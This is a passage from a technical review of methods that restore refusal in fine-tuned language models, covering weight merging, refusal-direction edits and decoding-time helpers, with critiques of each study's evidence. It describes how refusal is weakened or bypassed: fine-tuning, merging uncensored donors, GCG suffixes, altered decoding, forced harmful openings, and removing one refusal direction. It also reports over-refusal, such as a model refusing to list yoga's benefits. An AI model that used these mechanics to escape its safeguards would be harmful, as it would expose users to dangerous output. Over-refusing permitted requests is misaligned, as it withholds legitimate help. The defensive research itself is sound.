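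Averaging also depends on the aligned model having strong refusal. It can do little for a model like Mistral-7B, which complied with almost half of the HarmBench prompts before any merging.

### Averaging only some layers

If fine-tuning weakens refusal in some layers and builds skill in others, averaging every layer needlessly loses some of that skill. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages only the layers that fail a safety test. It averages them with a safer copy of the aligned model, trained on a few hundred to a few thousand harmful prompts with safe answers, instead of the aligned model itself.

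The test compares each layer's LoRA update, ΔW, with the difference V between the aligned model and its pre-trained ancestor:

$$C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}, \qquad \rho = \cos(\Delta W,\; C\,\Delta W)$$

Multiplying by C keeps mainly the part of the update that lies along the directions in V. If little of the update lies there, the cosine similarity ρ is low. When ρ is below a threshold, usually 0.65 to 0.75, the layer's update becomes a mixture:

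$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

With α at 0.7 or 0.8, most of each mixed layer still comes from the fine-tuned model. The rule selected 28 of 64 updates in Llama-2 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. All of this runs on an ordinary processor, and the safe copy needs training only once for each aligned model.

The researchers fine-tuned four aligned models on school mathematics and on biomedical questions, then compared several repairs. The table averages their eight combinations of model and task. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts:

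| Model | Judged harmful | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, before fine-tuning | 12.2% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 23.2% | 70.3% |
| RESTA | 13.4% | 62.4% |
| Averaging all layers with the aligned model | 14.1% | 67.0% |
| SafeLoRA | 16.4% | 71.0% |
| SafeMERGE | 8.9% | 71.0% |
| Safe examples mixed into the training data | 12.0% | 70.3% |

SafeLoRA uses the same similarity test but projects the layers that fail it onto the directions in V instead of averaging them. RESTA lost about five-sixths of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, averaging every layer lost about a third, and SafeMERGE lost none on average. A second classifier, ShieldGemma, gave almost the same harm scores.

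SafeMERGE's safety advantage comes partly from the safe copy it merges in. That copy gave harmful answers to only 1–7% of DirectHarm prompts, so SafeMERGE could end up safer than the aligned model. Averaging with the aligned model meant using a less safe model than that copy. Training on harmful prompts alone can also cause over-refusal, and Djuhera and colleagues report no test on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For both SafeMERGE and the competing methods, they chose most settings on the same prompts they used for the final scores. A check on one model with separate prompts for tuning gave nearly the same threshold and similar results.

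The selection rule does not depend on whether an update strengthens or weakens refusal. Djuhera and colleagues interpret a low ρ as an update that is orthogonal or opposed to safety, but multiplying by V and its transpose can never reverse an update's direction, so ρ is never negative. The toy task vector (0.4, −0.3) and the vector (0.4, 0.3), which would strengthen refusal, both have ρ = 0.6 and fail a threshold of 0.7. An update of (0, −0.3), which only weakens refusal, has ρ = 1 and passes.

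The method may work for a reason other than the one its designers give: mixing in the safe copy could account for most of the effect, whichever layers receive it. Djuhera and colleagues tried choosing layers by the size of the change instead of its direction. For Llama-3.1, this left 17.4% of answers harmful and cut mathematics accuracy to 42.1%, compared with 73.8% for the original Llama. That merge had evidently damaged the model, so it makes a poor comparison. Averaging the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a better test of the selection rule.

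### Projecting a task vector before merging

The third family acts before the damage reaches the merged model. Ma and colleagues call their version SubSafe-Merge. It reuses the directions from their attempt to predict losses, those in which the aligned model differs most from its uncensored copy. With the k strongest in each layer as the columns of a matrix U, it removes them from every task vector in the merge:

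$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(I - U U^{\top})\, f(\tau_i)$$

This method requires no training or harmful data, only the public uncensored copy. The main computation is one decomposition per layer. Using k = 1 instead of k = 8 gave the same repair on Qwen.

The main test merged an uncensored donor into the same three aligned models as before, with λ = 0.6. Attack success on HarmBench again required two judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, to agree:

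| Aligned model | Attack success: unmerged | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge | School mathematics: plain → SubSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% | 18% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 31% | 18% | 69% → 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 59% | 48% | 49% → 49% |

The repair brought all three back to their starting level. Reducing λ to 0.2 instead left the rate at 26% on Qwen. Against an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, the repair cut the success rate on 50 prompts from 34% to 16% on Llama, but only from 68% to 66% on Mistral. Projection can remove harm that a donor brings, but it cannot strengthen an aligned model that was already easy to attack.

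Nearly all of this donor's task vector lies in the directions that the method removes, so projection left almost nothing of the donor, and the restored model was nearly the original aligned model. Its mathematics score held because the donor had no new mathematical skill for projection to remove. The experiment confirms that projection can cancel a harmful donor, but it does not show that projection can separate harm from skill when a donor has both.

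The method failed on the donors that could have tested such a separation. On Qwen, the merge with the Alpaca fine-tune had an attack success rate of 29% with projection and 28% without it. For the merge with the donor uncensored by further training, the rates were 45% with projection and 47% without it. Almost none of either task vector lay in the chosen directions, so projection had almost nothing to remove. These cases matter most, because few people would knowingly merge an uncensored donor into a model they want to keep safe.

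Ma and colleagues also report that SubSafe-Merge and SafeMERGE performed equally well on fixed prompts. But their version of SafeMERGE deletes whole layers whose updates lie in the safety directions, whereas Djuhera and colleagues intervene in layers whose updates lie mostly outside their own safety directions. The two rules choose nearly opposite layers, so the comparison does not test the published method. SafeLoRA and SubSafe-Merge also take opposite approaches, since SafeLoRA keeps only the part of an update that lies in its safety directions and SubSafe-Merge removes that part. The methods can differ this much because they use different reference models. An aligned model differs from its pre-trained ancestor in almost everything that post-training taught it, so an update that stays within those directions might be harmless. When the reference is an uncensored copy, the difference is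 little more than refusal, so a large overlap is a warning sign.

### Choosing individual weights

Other methods edit particular weights instead of directions. LED-Merging (Location-Election-Disjoint) locates the neurons that matter most to each model, selects which of them to protect, and keeps conflicting updates apart. It is designed to stop safety and skill from interfering with each other in the same weights during a merge, so there is no safety vector to add afterwards.

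Circuit-restricted editing selects weights by their effect on refusal. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) run the model twice on each harmful prompt, once with the start of a refusal appended and once with the start of a compliant answer. They estimate how much each internal channel contributes to the difference in the model's next word between the two runs, and select the top 15–20% of the channels they consider. The selected channels hold less than 5% of the model's weights.

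They then train two copies of the model, changing only those weights. One copy learns to refuse the harmful prompts and the other to comply. The difference between the copies serves as a safety vector:

$$\theta_{\text{edited}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{refusing}} - \theta_{\text{complying}})$$

The experiments added refusal to aligned models instead of restoring it in damaged ones, so they are only indirect evidence about repair. The researchers chose α to maximize refusal while keeping over-refusal, the rate of refusing harmless prompts, below 10%, or below 15% for health and legal topics. A trained refusal detector and a judge model scored the answers, and an answer counted as a refusal if either labeled it one.

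The edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on prompts about crime from 42.2% to 83.6%, and on harmless prompts from 1.2% to 2.6%. With the same kind of edit but no selection step, the model refused slightly more harmful prompts (86.0%) but about six times as many harmless ones (15.4%).

Selection did not always help. For sexual content, the same model refused almost the same share of harmful prompts with the restricted and unrestricted edits, but it refused 7.2% of harmless prompts with the restricted edit and 3.8% with the unrestricted one. The crime edit reduced the model's skills only slightly, with its school mathematics score falling from 84.4% to 83.2%. It also raised refusal on the 44 topics of SORRY-Bench from 75.0% to 95.2%, so its effect was not limited to crime.

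### Whether refusal has directions of its own

Both filtering a safety vector and projecting a task vector assume that refusal occupies directions that other abilities mostly do not use. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue against this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They subtracted the pre-trained model's weights from those of the aligned model and, separately, from those of a safety-tuned model, then took the strongest directions in each difference as candidate safety directions.

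One experiment fine-tuned models on either mathematics or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate directions. GPT-4o-mini rated answers to AdvBench from 1 (least harmful) to 5. Compared with random directions, the candidate directions preserved more of the harmful behaviour, but also more of the mathematical skill. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions.

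In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned on a mix of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then tried to reduce the harm by removing the candidate directions from the update. Accuracy and the harm score fell together, whereas the harm score should have fallen faster if those directions had held the harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning raised mathematics accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81 and the harm score from 1.30 to 1.96. With projection at half rank, accuracy was 0.75 and the harm score 1.60, so the model lost most of its accuracy gain but kept almost half of the increase in harm.

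The researchers also looked for safety directions beyond their candidates. They measured how far the main directions of different updates overlap, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. Alignment training increases refusal and harmful training reduces it, so if both acted through a shared safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. Instead, useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. For safety-tuned models, the largest overlap was between the safety update and the mathematics update. The researchers also found no single layer that separated safety from skill.

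In a final experiment, the internal activations for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics prompts. This is weaker evidence against steering with a refusal direction, because that direction is a difference between averages, and two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still have different averages.

The objection applies most directly to SafeLoRA and to SafeMERGE's selection rule, which use the difference between an aligned model and its ancestor. It is weaker against methods that use the difference between the aligned model and an unsafe copy of it, because that difference leaves out most of what instruction training taught. Ma and colleagues tested this narrower kind of subspace by removing a single direction per layer from the aligned Qwen model. Its attack success rate on HarmBench rose from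 20% to 64%, while its accuracy fell only from 80% to 79% in mathematics and from 74% to 73% on a test of general knowledge. Some directions therefore matter far more to refusal than to these skills. LSSF's results also suggest this, because its filtered safety vector raised safety without the damage that the whole vector caused.

But fine-tuning does not necessarily damage refusal along a direction that refusal depends on. In Ma and colleagues' failed cases, the Alpaca donor and the donor uncensored by further training both weakened refusal with almost no change along the directions that SubSafe-Merge removes. Projection works when someone has weakened refusal along a known direction, but it has yet to work on the losses that ordinary fine-tuning causes. Adding a safety vector or averaging weights can compensate for a loss without locating it. Both are therefore better-supported choices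 than projection after benign fine-tuning, provided that someone checks the restored model for lost skill and over-refusal.

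## Restoring refusal with a refusal direction

The repairs in the previous section work by comparing the weights of two models. Refusal is also visible in the activations of a single model, the numbers each layer computes while the model reads a prompt. An aligned model's activations shift in a consistent direction when a prompt is harmful, and a small edit to the weights can strengthen that shift.

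### Choosing a direction

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector for every token. In a Llama model with seven billion weights, this vector has 4,096 entries. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these vectors on harmful and harmless prompts. For layer l and token position i, the candidate direction is the difference between two averages:

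$$r_i^{(l)} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\, x_i^{(l)} \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\, x_i^{(l)}$$

They averaged over 128 prompts of each kind. They read the vectors only at the template tokens between the user's request and the answer, after the model has processed the whole request. Each pair of layer and token gives one candidate, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160.

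They then tried every candidate on 32 more prompts of each kind. The chosen direction must affect whether the model refuses harmful prompts, cause refusals when added to the activations for harmless prompts, and otherwise change the model's predictions very little. The procedure also skips the last fifth of the layers because they are too close to where the model chooses the next word.

Adding the chosen direction at its own layer made models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. A fixed push along r therefore produces refusals regardless of the request, so a useful repair has to push harder on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

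### SPECTRA

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, try to make the size of the push depend on the prompt. Their method, SPECTRA (Spectral Refusal Alignment), edits one layer of the fine-tuned model:

1. Find the aligned model's refusal direction r.
2. Find the layer that gives the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction. In four of the five models they repaired, it came earlier than the aligned model's layer.
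3. Run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and record the outputs of the two matrices in that layer that write to the running vector. As in LSSF, keep the ρ strongest directions of these outputs as the columns of U, so that Π = UUᵀ projects onto them.
4. Change each matrix W to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W$$

Let h = Wx be the matrix's output before the edit. The output afterwards is

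$$h' = W'x = Wx + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\Pi W x$$
$$\phantom{h'} = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\, r$$

The bracket is a single number, so the edit moves the output only along r, by a distance that depends on how far the projected output already points that way. Chhabra and colleagues infer that the edit moves the output a lot for harmful prompts, whose outputs lie inside the subspace, and very little for harmless prompts, whose outputs lie mostly outside it.

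### Whether harmless prompts escape the push

The subspace is too large to exclude harmless prompts. Π keeps 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions for the medical and finance versions of Llama-2, and 3,096 for the legal version. A random vector would therefore retain about half of its squared length in the first two models and three-quarters in the third. Harmless prompts probably retain more, since they share grammar and format with harmful ones. Most of the selectivity must therefore come from r, along which harmful and harmless prompts differ on average.

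The bracket can also be negative. Suppose r = (1, 0), Π keeps everything and α = 0.1. An output of (5, 1) becomes (5.5, 1), which is further towards refusal, while an output of (−3, 2) becomes (−3.3, 2), which is further away from it. Replacing r with −r would not change the edit, because the two minus signs cancel. SPECTRA therefore amplifies an output's existing component along r, whether it points towards refusal or away from it. On a harmless prompt, a negative bracket would do no damage and might reduce over-refusal. On a harmful prompt that the model fails to recognise as harmful, such as a well-disguised jailbreak, it would weaken refusal further.

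Chhabra and colleagues tested selectivity by dividing the average size of the bracket on harmful prompts by its average size on harmless ones. At the last token before the answer, the aligned model's direction was strongly selective. But they took absolute values, so the ratio doesn't show how often the bracket was negative. The edit increased the average output along r on harmful prompts, which suggests that the bracket is usually positive there. Signed values for individual prompts, including jailbreaks, would show how often it is negative.

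### Which direction and which layer

Before adding the projection, Chhabra and colleagues compared directions and layers on the medical Llama-2 under two attacks. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. Altered decoding changes how the model picks its next token, and they ran it without the usual chat template.

| Direction taken from | Layer edited | GCG success | Altered decoding success |
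|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | 31% | 18.4% |
| Aligned model | 13 (fine-tuned model's layer) | 4% | 10.8% |
| Aligned model | 14 (aligned model's layer) | 20% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 13 | 25% | 16.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 27% | 18.6% |

The aligned model's direction worked best when applied at the layer where the fine-tuned model's own direction lies. Fine-tuning had reduced the output along each direction by roughly a quarter, and almost none of that loss came from the weights of layer 13. Earlier layers sent a weaker signal, and the edit compensates for this.

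The comparison is confounded because the aligned model's direction came from the last token before the answer, and the fine-tuned model's came from four tokens earlier. Chhabra and colleagues found little selectivity at the earlier position for either direction, so the choice of token could explain part of the difference. A control that used the difference between the two directions also cut GCG success to 4%, but it raised compliance with ordinary harmful prompts from 0% to 3%.

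### How much refusal SPECTRA restored

The full method was tried on three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and two of Gemma-2-9B, all of them public fine-tunes. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after the edit:

| Fine-tuned model | Ordinary harmful prompts | Harmful prompts from its own field | GCG | Altered decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | 18.4% → 9.6% |
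| Llama-2, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | 29.6% → 23.2% |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | 29.0% → 29.0% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.6% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | 49.2% → 16.0% |

Four of the five models complied with at most one of the 100 ordinary prompts before any repair, so there was almost no lost refusal to restore on those prompts. Only the finance version of Gemma had clearly lost some, and the repair restored it fully. The other gains were on attacks and specialised prompts. They could be useful, but the main results omit the aligned models' rates on the same tests, so it is unclear how much of the weakness fine-tuning caused.

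The gains in specialised fields also vary in size. On the 142 finance prompts, successes fell from 12 to 10 for Llama and from 102 to 10 for Gemma. Chhabra and colleagues needed no specialised safety data for the edit, but they tuned its strength and rank separately for each model. A classifier that detects harm, not refusal, supplied the labels for most of these tests.

To test for over-refusal, they sent 1,000 Alpaca instructions to each model and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the answers. The false refusal rate changed by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points. On the same test, the average increase was 94 points for simply adding a refusal direction to the activations, 15 for SafeMERGE and 7.5 for ROSI, a weight edit described below.

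These figures support the claim that SPECTRA causes few false refusals on ordinary requests. They are weaker evidence about requests that merely look harmful, because Alpaca contains few of them. The comparison with other methods also omits how much each one improved safety. Any method would cause fewer false refusals at a weaker setting, so a fair ranking would first match the methods on how often they refuse harmful prompts.

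Restoring refusal mostly preserved the models' other abilities. On five tests of reasoning and comprehension, the largest drop was from 91% to 86%, for the finance version of Gemma on yes-or-no questions. That model also had the largest safety gain and the largest rise in false refusals.

### One patch for a family of models

SPECTRA needs a separate calculation for every fine-tuned model. Han and Takahashi, whose audit of public fine-tunes appeared earlier, designed the Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) to avoid this. They compute a patch once from the aligned model and add it to any fine-tune in the same family:

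$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W)$$

Here v is a refusal direction of length 1 and W is a weight matrix. The formula is SPECTRA's without the projection, so it also amplifies whatever component an output already has along v, whether toward refusal or away from it. The patch has rank one, meaning that every change it makes to an output lies along v. It fits the standard file format for LoRA adapters, so an operator can attach it to a model and remove it later.

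In the main version, each layer has its own direction, and λ is 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the large ones. Computing the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single GPU.

The table gives the average scores, where higher is always better. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the model accepts:

| Family | Model | Safety | Over-refusal score | Capability |
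|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Aligned | 55.8 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| | Fine-tuned (8 models) | 50.9 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| | With patch | 59.3 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Aligned | 64.0 | 46.4 | 31.2 |
| | Fine-tuned (4 models) | 64.7 | 26.3 | 22.0 |
| | With patch | 68.2 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Aligned | 64.6 | 35.1 | 36.5 |
| | Fine-tuned (4 models) | 66.0 | 31.3 | 23.1 |
| | With patch | 67.2 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
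| Qwen3.5-27B | Aligned | 55.0 | 44.6 | 51.4 |
| | Fine-tuned (4 models) | 52.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 |
| | With patch | 58.3 | 33.5 | 40.5 |

Fine-tuning lowered the small Llama models' safety by about 4.9 points, and the patch raised it by about 8.5, to above the aligned model's level. The over-refusal score fell by 2.1 points but stayed just above the aligned model's. Average capability did not change, but the aligned Llama scored only 16.9, so this test could easily miss damage.

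In the other families, the patch mostly added safety to models that were already fairly safe. The small Qwen fine-tunes were already as safe as their aligned model. Their main problem was over-refusal, which the patch made slightly worse. The tradeoff was clearer in the larger models, such as the 27-billion-weight Qwen models, which gained 5.6 points on safety but lost 7.6 on over-refusal. The patch lowered the average over-refusal score, where lower is worse, in all four families.

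A stronger version used one direction for every layer with λ = 1. It raised the small Qwen models' safety by 12.2 points, but they then accepted only 4.6% of harmless prompts and lost 12.8 points of capability.

The choice of harmless prompts matters too. Han and Takahashi had computed the harmless average from exam questions and prompts that invite over-refusal. With that average, the patch worsened over-refusal on Vikhr, one of the Llama fine-tunes, lowering its score by 4.8 points. When ordinary Alpaca instructions were used for the average, the score rose by 1.2 points. The same swap turned a loss of 4.2 points into a gain of 4.5 on a Qwen model trained on harmful data, but reduced the safety gain by 3 points. Subtracting the harmless average seems to push the model away from whatever it normally does with those prompts, including answering them.

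The angle between a fine-tune's refusal direction and the aligned model's poorly predicted both how much safety the fine-tune had lost and how the patch would affect it. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.18 for Aegis, yet Aegis's average score across safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and capability rose by 6.5 points. Sushi-Coder's direction had hardly moved, and its average rose by 0.1 points.

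The 8.5-point gain on Llama also depends heavily on the scoring method. It was measured by a majority vote of three judges, while string rules applied to the same answers showed a gain of only 1.2 points. With two of the eight fine-tunes left out, one judge's scores showed a gain of 12.1 points, and the other two judges' scores each showed a loss of 0.1. The held-out prompts came from the same test sets as the prompts used to build the patch, so even the majority-vote result may not carry over to new kinds of request.

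### The comparison with RESTA and SafetyLock

Han and Takahashi tested two other repairs, RESTA and SafetyLock, on the same Llama fine-tunes. RESTA adds a safety vector. SafetyLock, described in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), adds directions to selected attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between tokens.

Zhu and colleagues build SafetyLock by running the aligned model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same questions. They train a simple classifier on each attention head's activations and keep the heads that best separate the two kinds of answer, 24 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each head's direction is the average difference between its activations on safe and unsafe answers. The method then adds a fixed amount of that direction to the head's output, either while the model runs or permanently by changing the model's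 bias terms (constants that a layer adds to every output).

Zhu and colleagues report that this cut attack success in fine-tuned models from 54.2% to 0.03%, while the response rate slipped only from 99.4% to 98.1%. Han and Takahashi found a much higher price. The changes below are in points, relative to the unrepaired fine-tunes:

| Repair | Safety | Over-refusal score | Capability | Average, including cyber misuse |
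|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDA | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |

SafetyLock is likely to cause over-refusal because it applies the same push to every prompt. The amount of damage may depend partly on the experimental setup. Zhu and colleagues used models with at least eight billion weights that they had fine-tuned themselves, some on openly harmful data. Han and Takahashi used public models with one billion weights and applied the push at a single strength, which they did not tune.

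The choice between SDA and RESTA depends on which side effect matters more. SDA improved safety by 2.6 points more than RESTA, but RESTA was the only repair that improved both safety and over-refusal. The 2.6-point lead is weak evidence that SDA is safer, because the safety gain changes so much with the judge. Convenience is a stronger reason to choose SDA, since its patch is small and removable, while RESTA changes weights throughout the model.

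### Models without a refusal direction to find

SPECTRA and SDA take their direction from an aligned model, while rank-one safety injection (ROSI) takes it from the model being repaired, which is a problem if that model hardly ever refuses. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Turning the Spell Around* with four Dolphin models, whose makers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety.

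They solved it by giving each model standing instructions to reject harmful requests, then measuring the direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. After the edit they removed the instructions. The table gives not-harmful rates on 550 harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge:

| Dolphin model | Before | After ROSI | After ROSI, direction measured without the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
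| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

Without the instructions, three of the four models became less safe. A model that answers both harmful and harmless prompts still has different activations for them because the topics differ. The difference between the average activations then mostly reflects topic, so there is no reason to expect that strengthening it would cause refusal. The instructions make the model treat the two groups differently, and the method can then measure that difference.

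With the instructions, all four models still complied with at least 99.4% of 512 harmless Alpaca requests, and their scores on knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed. But the restored refusal did not extend far beyond the 550 requests. The Llama-3.1-8B version had a perfect score on those, yet attacks on it still succeeded 47.2% of the time on HarmBench, compared with 54.7% before the edit. A different judge, WildGuard, scored HarmBench, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two results.

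Abu Shairah and colleagues also strengthened refusal in models that were already aligned, but the smallest ones then refused more harmless requests. Qwen2.5-0.5B's not-harmful rate rose from 90.4% to 99.3%, while its compliance with harmless requests fell from 98.6% to 91.4%.

It is less clear why the edit works. ROSI changes every matrix that writes to the running vector:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, \hat{s}\, \bar{w}^{\top}$$

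Here ŝ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the edit moves the output along ŝ by α times w̄ᵀx. Since each row of W produces one entry of the output, w̄ᵀx is the average entry of Wx. An output of (5, 1, −3) has an average of 1 and moves towards refusal, while (−5, −1, 3) moves away from it. Nothing in the formula makes the average positive or ties it to harm, although Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the edit as a consistent push towards safety. Their results show that the edit often helps. A control with a random direction in place of ŝ, or with the sign reversed, would show how much of the benefit comes from the refusal direction.

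### More than one direction

All these methods treat refusal as a single direction, but several studies have found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Each cone contains every combination of its basis directions with weights of zero or more, and moving along any of these combinations strengthens refusal.

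In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. They computed 11 directions, each from at least 32 prompts that call for a refusal and as many harmless ones. Some sets concerned safety topics such as crime or hate speech. Others contained incomplete questions, requests for things the model cannot do, or questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. If all refusals shared a single direction, the 11 should have nearly coincided. The safety directions resembled each other more than they resembled the rest.

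Yet the directions had much the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations. They tested 100 prompts that call for a refusal and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. On Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusal to 92–100% on the prompts that call for it and 93–100% on the harmless ones, so the model's accuracy stayed at about 50%. The two refusal rates also rose together when the directions were added at lower strength. Results on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B were similar for most directions.

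To explain this, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation into a few active features from a large dictionary. A small core of features was active across all 11 kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one or a few kinds. The directions have similar effects because they all strengthen this core, though they differ in how they combine the more specific features. Some refusals outside safety, such as those for incomplete or impossible requests, also depend on components that the safety direction does not capture.

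A repair method therefore does not need to find exactly the right direction to make a model refuse more often, which may be why the aligned model's direction still works on fine-tunes whose own direction has moved. But if fine-tuning has weakened refusal only for fraud, for example, strengthening the shared core will also make the model more reluctant about everything else. The drop in over-refusal score in all four of Han and Takahashi's model families is consistent with this.

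The objection is strongest against SafetyLock and other methods that add a fixed vector, since Joad and colleagues tested that approach. SPECTRA varies its intervention with the prompt, so it could in principle do better. Its small effect on Alpaca requests is encouraging, but Alpaca is an easy test, whereas the model already refused half of the harmless prompts in Joad and colleagues' set by mistake. Testing SPECTRA on a similar set would show whether it helps the model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones or only makes it refuse more.

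The choice of direction also affects how a restored model words its refusals. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it is not human, while those from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar effect in Gemma-2-9B, where strengthening one component of the refusal direction produced mentions of unsafe content and strengthening another produced vaguer deflections. A restored model may therefore refuse in words that the aligned model seldom used, and a fixed list of refusal phrases could miss these refusals.

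## Restoring refusal while the model writes its answer

A second, aligned model can restore refusal by helping to choose the first few words of each answer, without changing the first model's weights. This can work because those words largely determine whether the rest of the answer is a refusal.

### Why the first few words matter

Aligned models begin their refusals with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to the harmful prompts of HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize", according to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They then forced similar openings on the pre-trained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of this model's answers harmful when no opening was forced, 5.4% when each answer had to begin with "I cannot fulfill", and 2.1% when it had to begin with "I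 apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text how such sentences usually continue.

The effect also works in reverse. When the researchers forced aligned models to begin their responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why safety training mostly changes the opening of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning raises each target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05, this factor is 0.95. Once the refusal is under way and the next word has a probability of 0.9, the factor is only 0.1. The formal proof assumes that later words are almost certain, but in two Llama models the average probability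 of those words levelled off at around 0.5, so the real effect is weaker than in the proof.

Fine-tuning also weakens refusal mainly at the start of the answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. A helper that supplies those tokens may undo much of the loss.

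### SafeDecoding

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, turned this idea into a defence against jailbreaks. They make an "expert" by fine-tuning a copy of the model on its own refusals to 36 harmful requests. For the first two tokens of each answer, both models predict the next token. The method keeps tokens that rank high in both lists and scores each one as

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

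where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α = 3. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the expert gives them 0.1 and 0.7. "Sure" then scores 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9 and "Sorry" scores 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9, so the answer begins with "Sorry". The original model writes everything after the second token alone, so the method adds only 3–7% to the running time.

On the chat model Vicuna-7B, SafeDecoding cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 100% to 4%, measured by string match. But 31 of 250 answers first refused and then agreed to help. The method also requires the model and its helper to share a vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens a model can write. This is always true if the helper is a copy of the same model, but usually not if it comes from another model family.

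### How ALIGNBEAM works

ALIGNBEAM, by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), removes the need for a shared vocabulary and for any training. Its helper is an existing aligned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has three billion weights. The method has four steps:

1. **Translate.** Both models read the prompt. The program takes the helper's 50 likeliest next tokens, turns each into text, and looks the text up in the main model's vocabulary. It drops any that would need more than one token there, about 12% when the models come from different families.
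2. **Mix.** Each remaining token gets the value α × (helper's probability) + (1 − α) × (main model's probability). The program then rescales the values to add up to 1.
3. **Extend.** The three tokens with the highest values each start a candidate answer. Mixing continues until each candidate has six tokens.
4. **Choose.** The main model finishes all three candidates alone. A small judge, the same Qwen model as the helper, rates each for harm from 1 to 5, and the program returns the safest.

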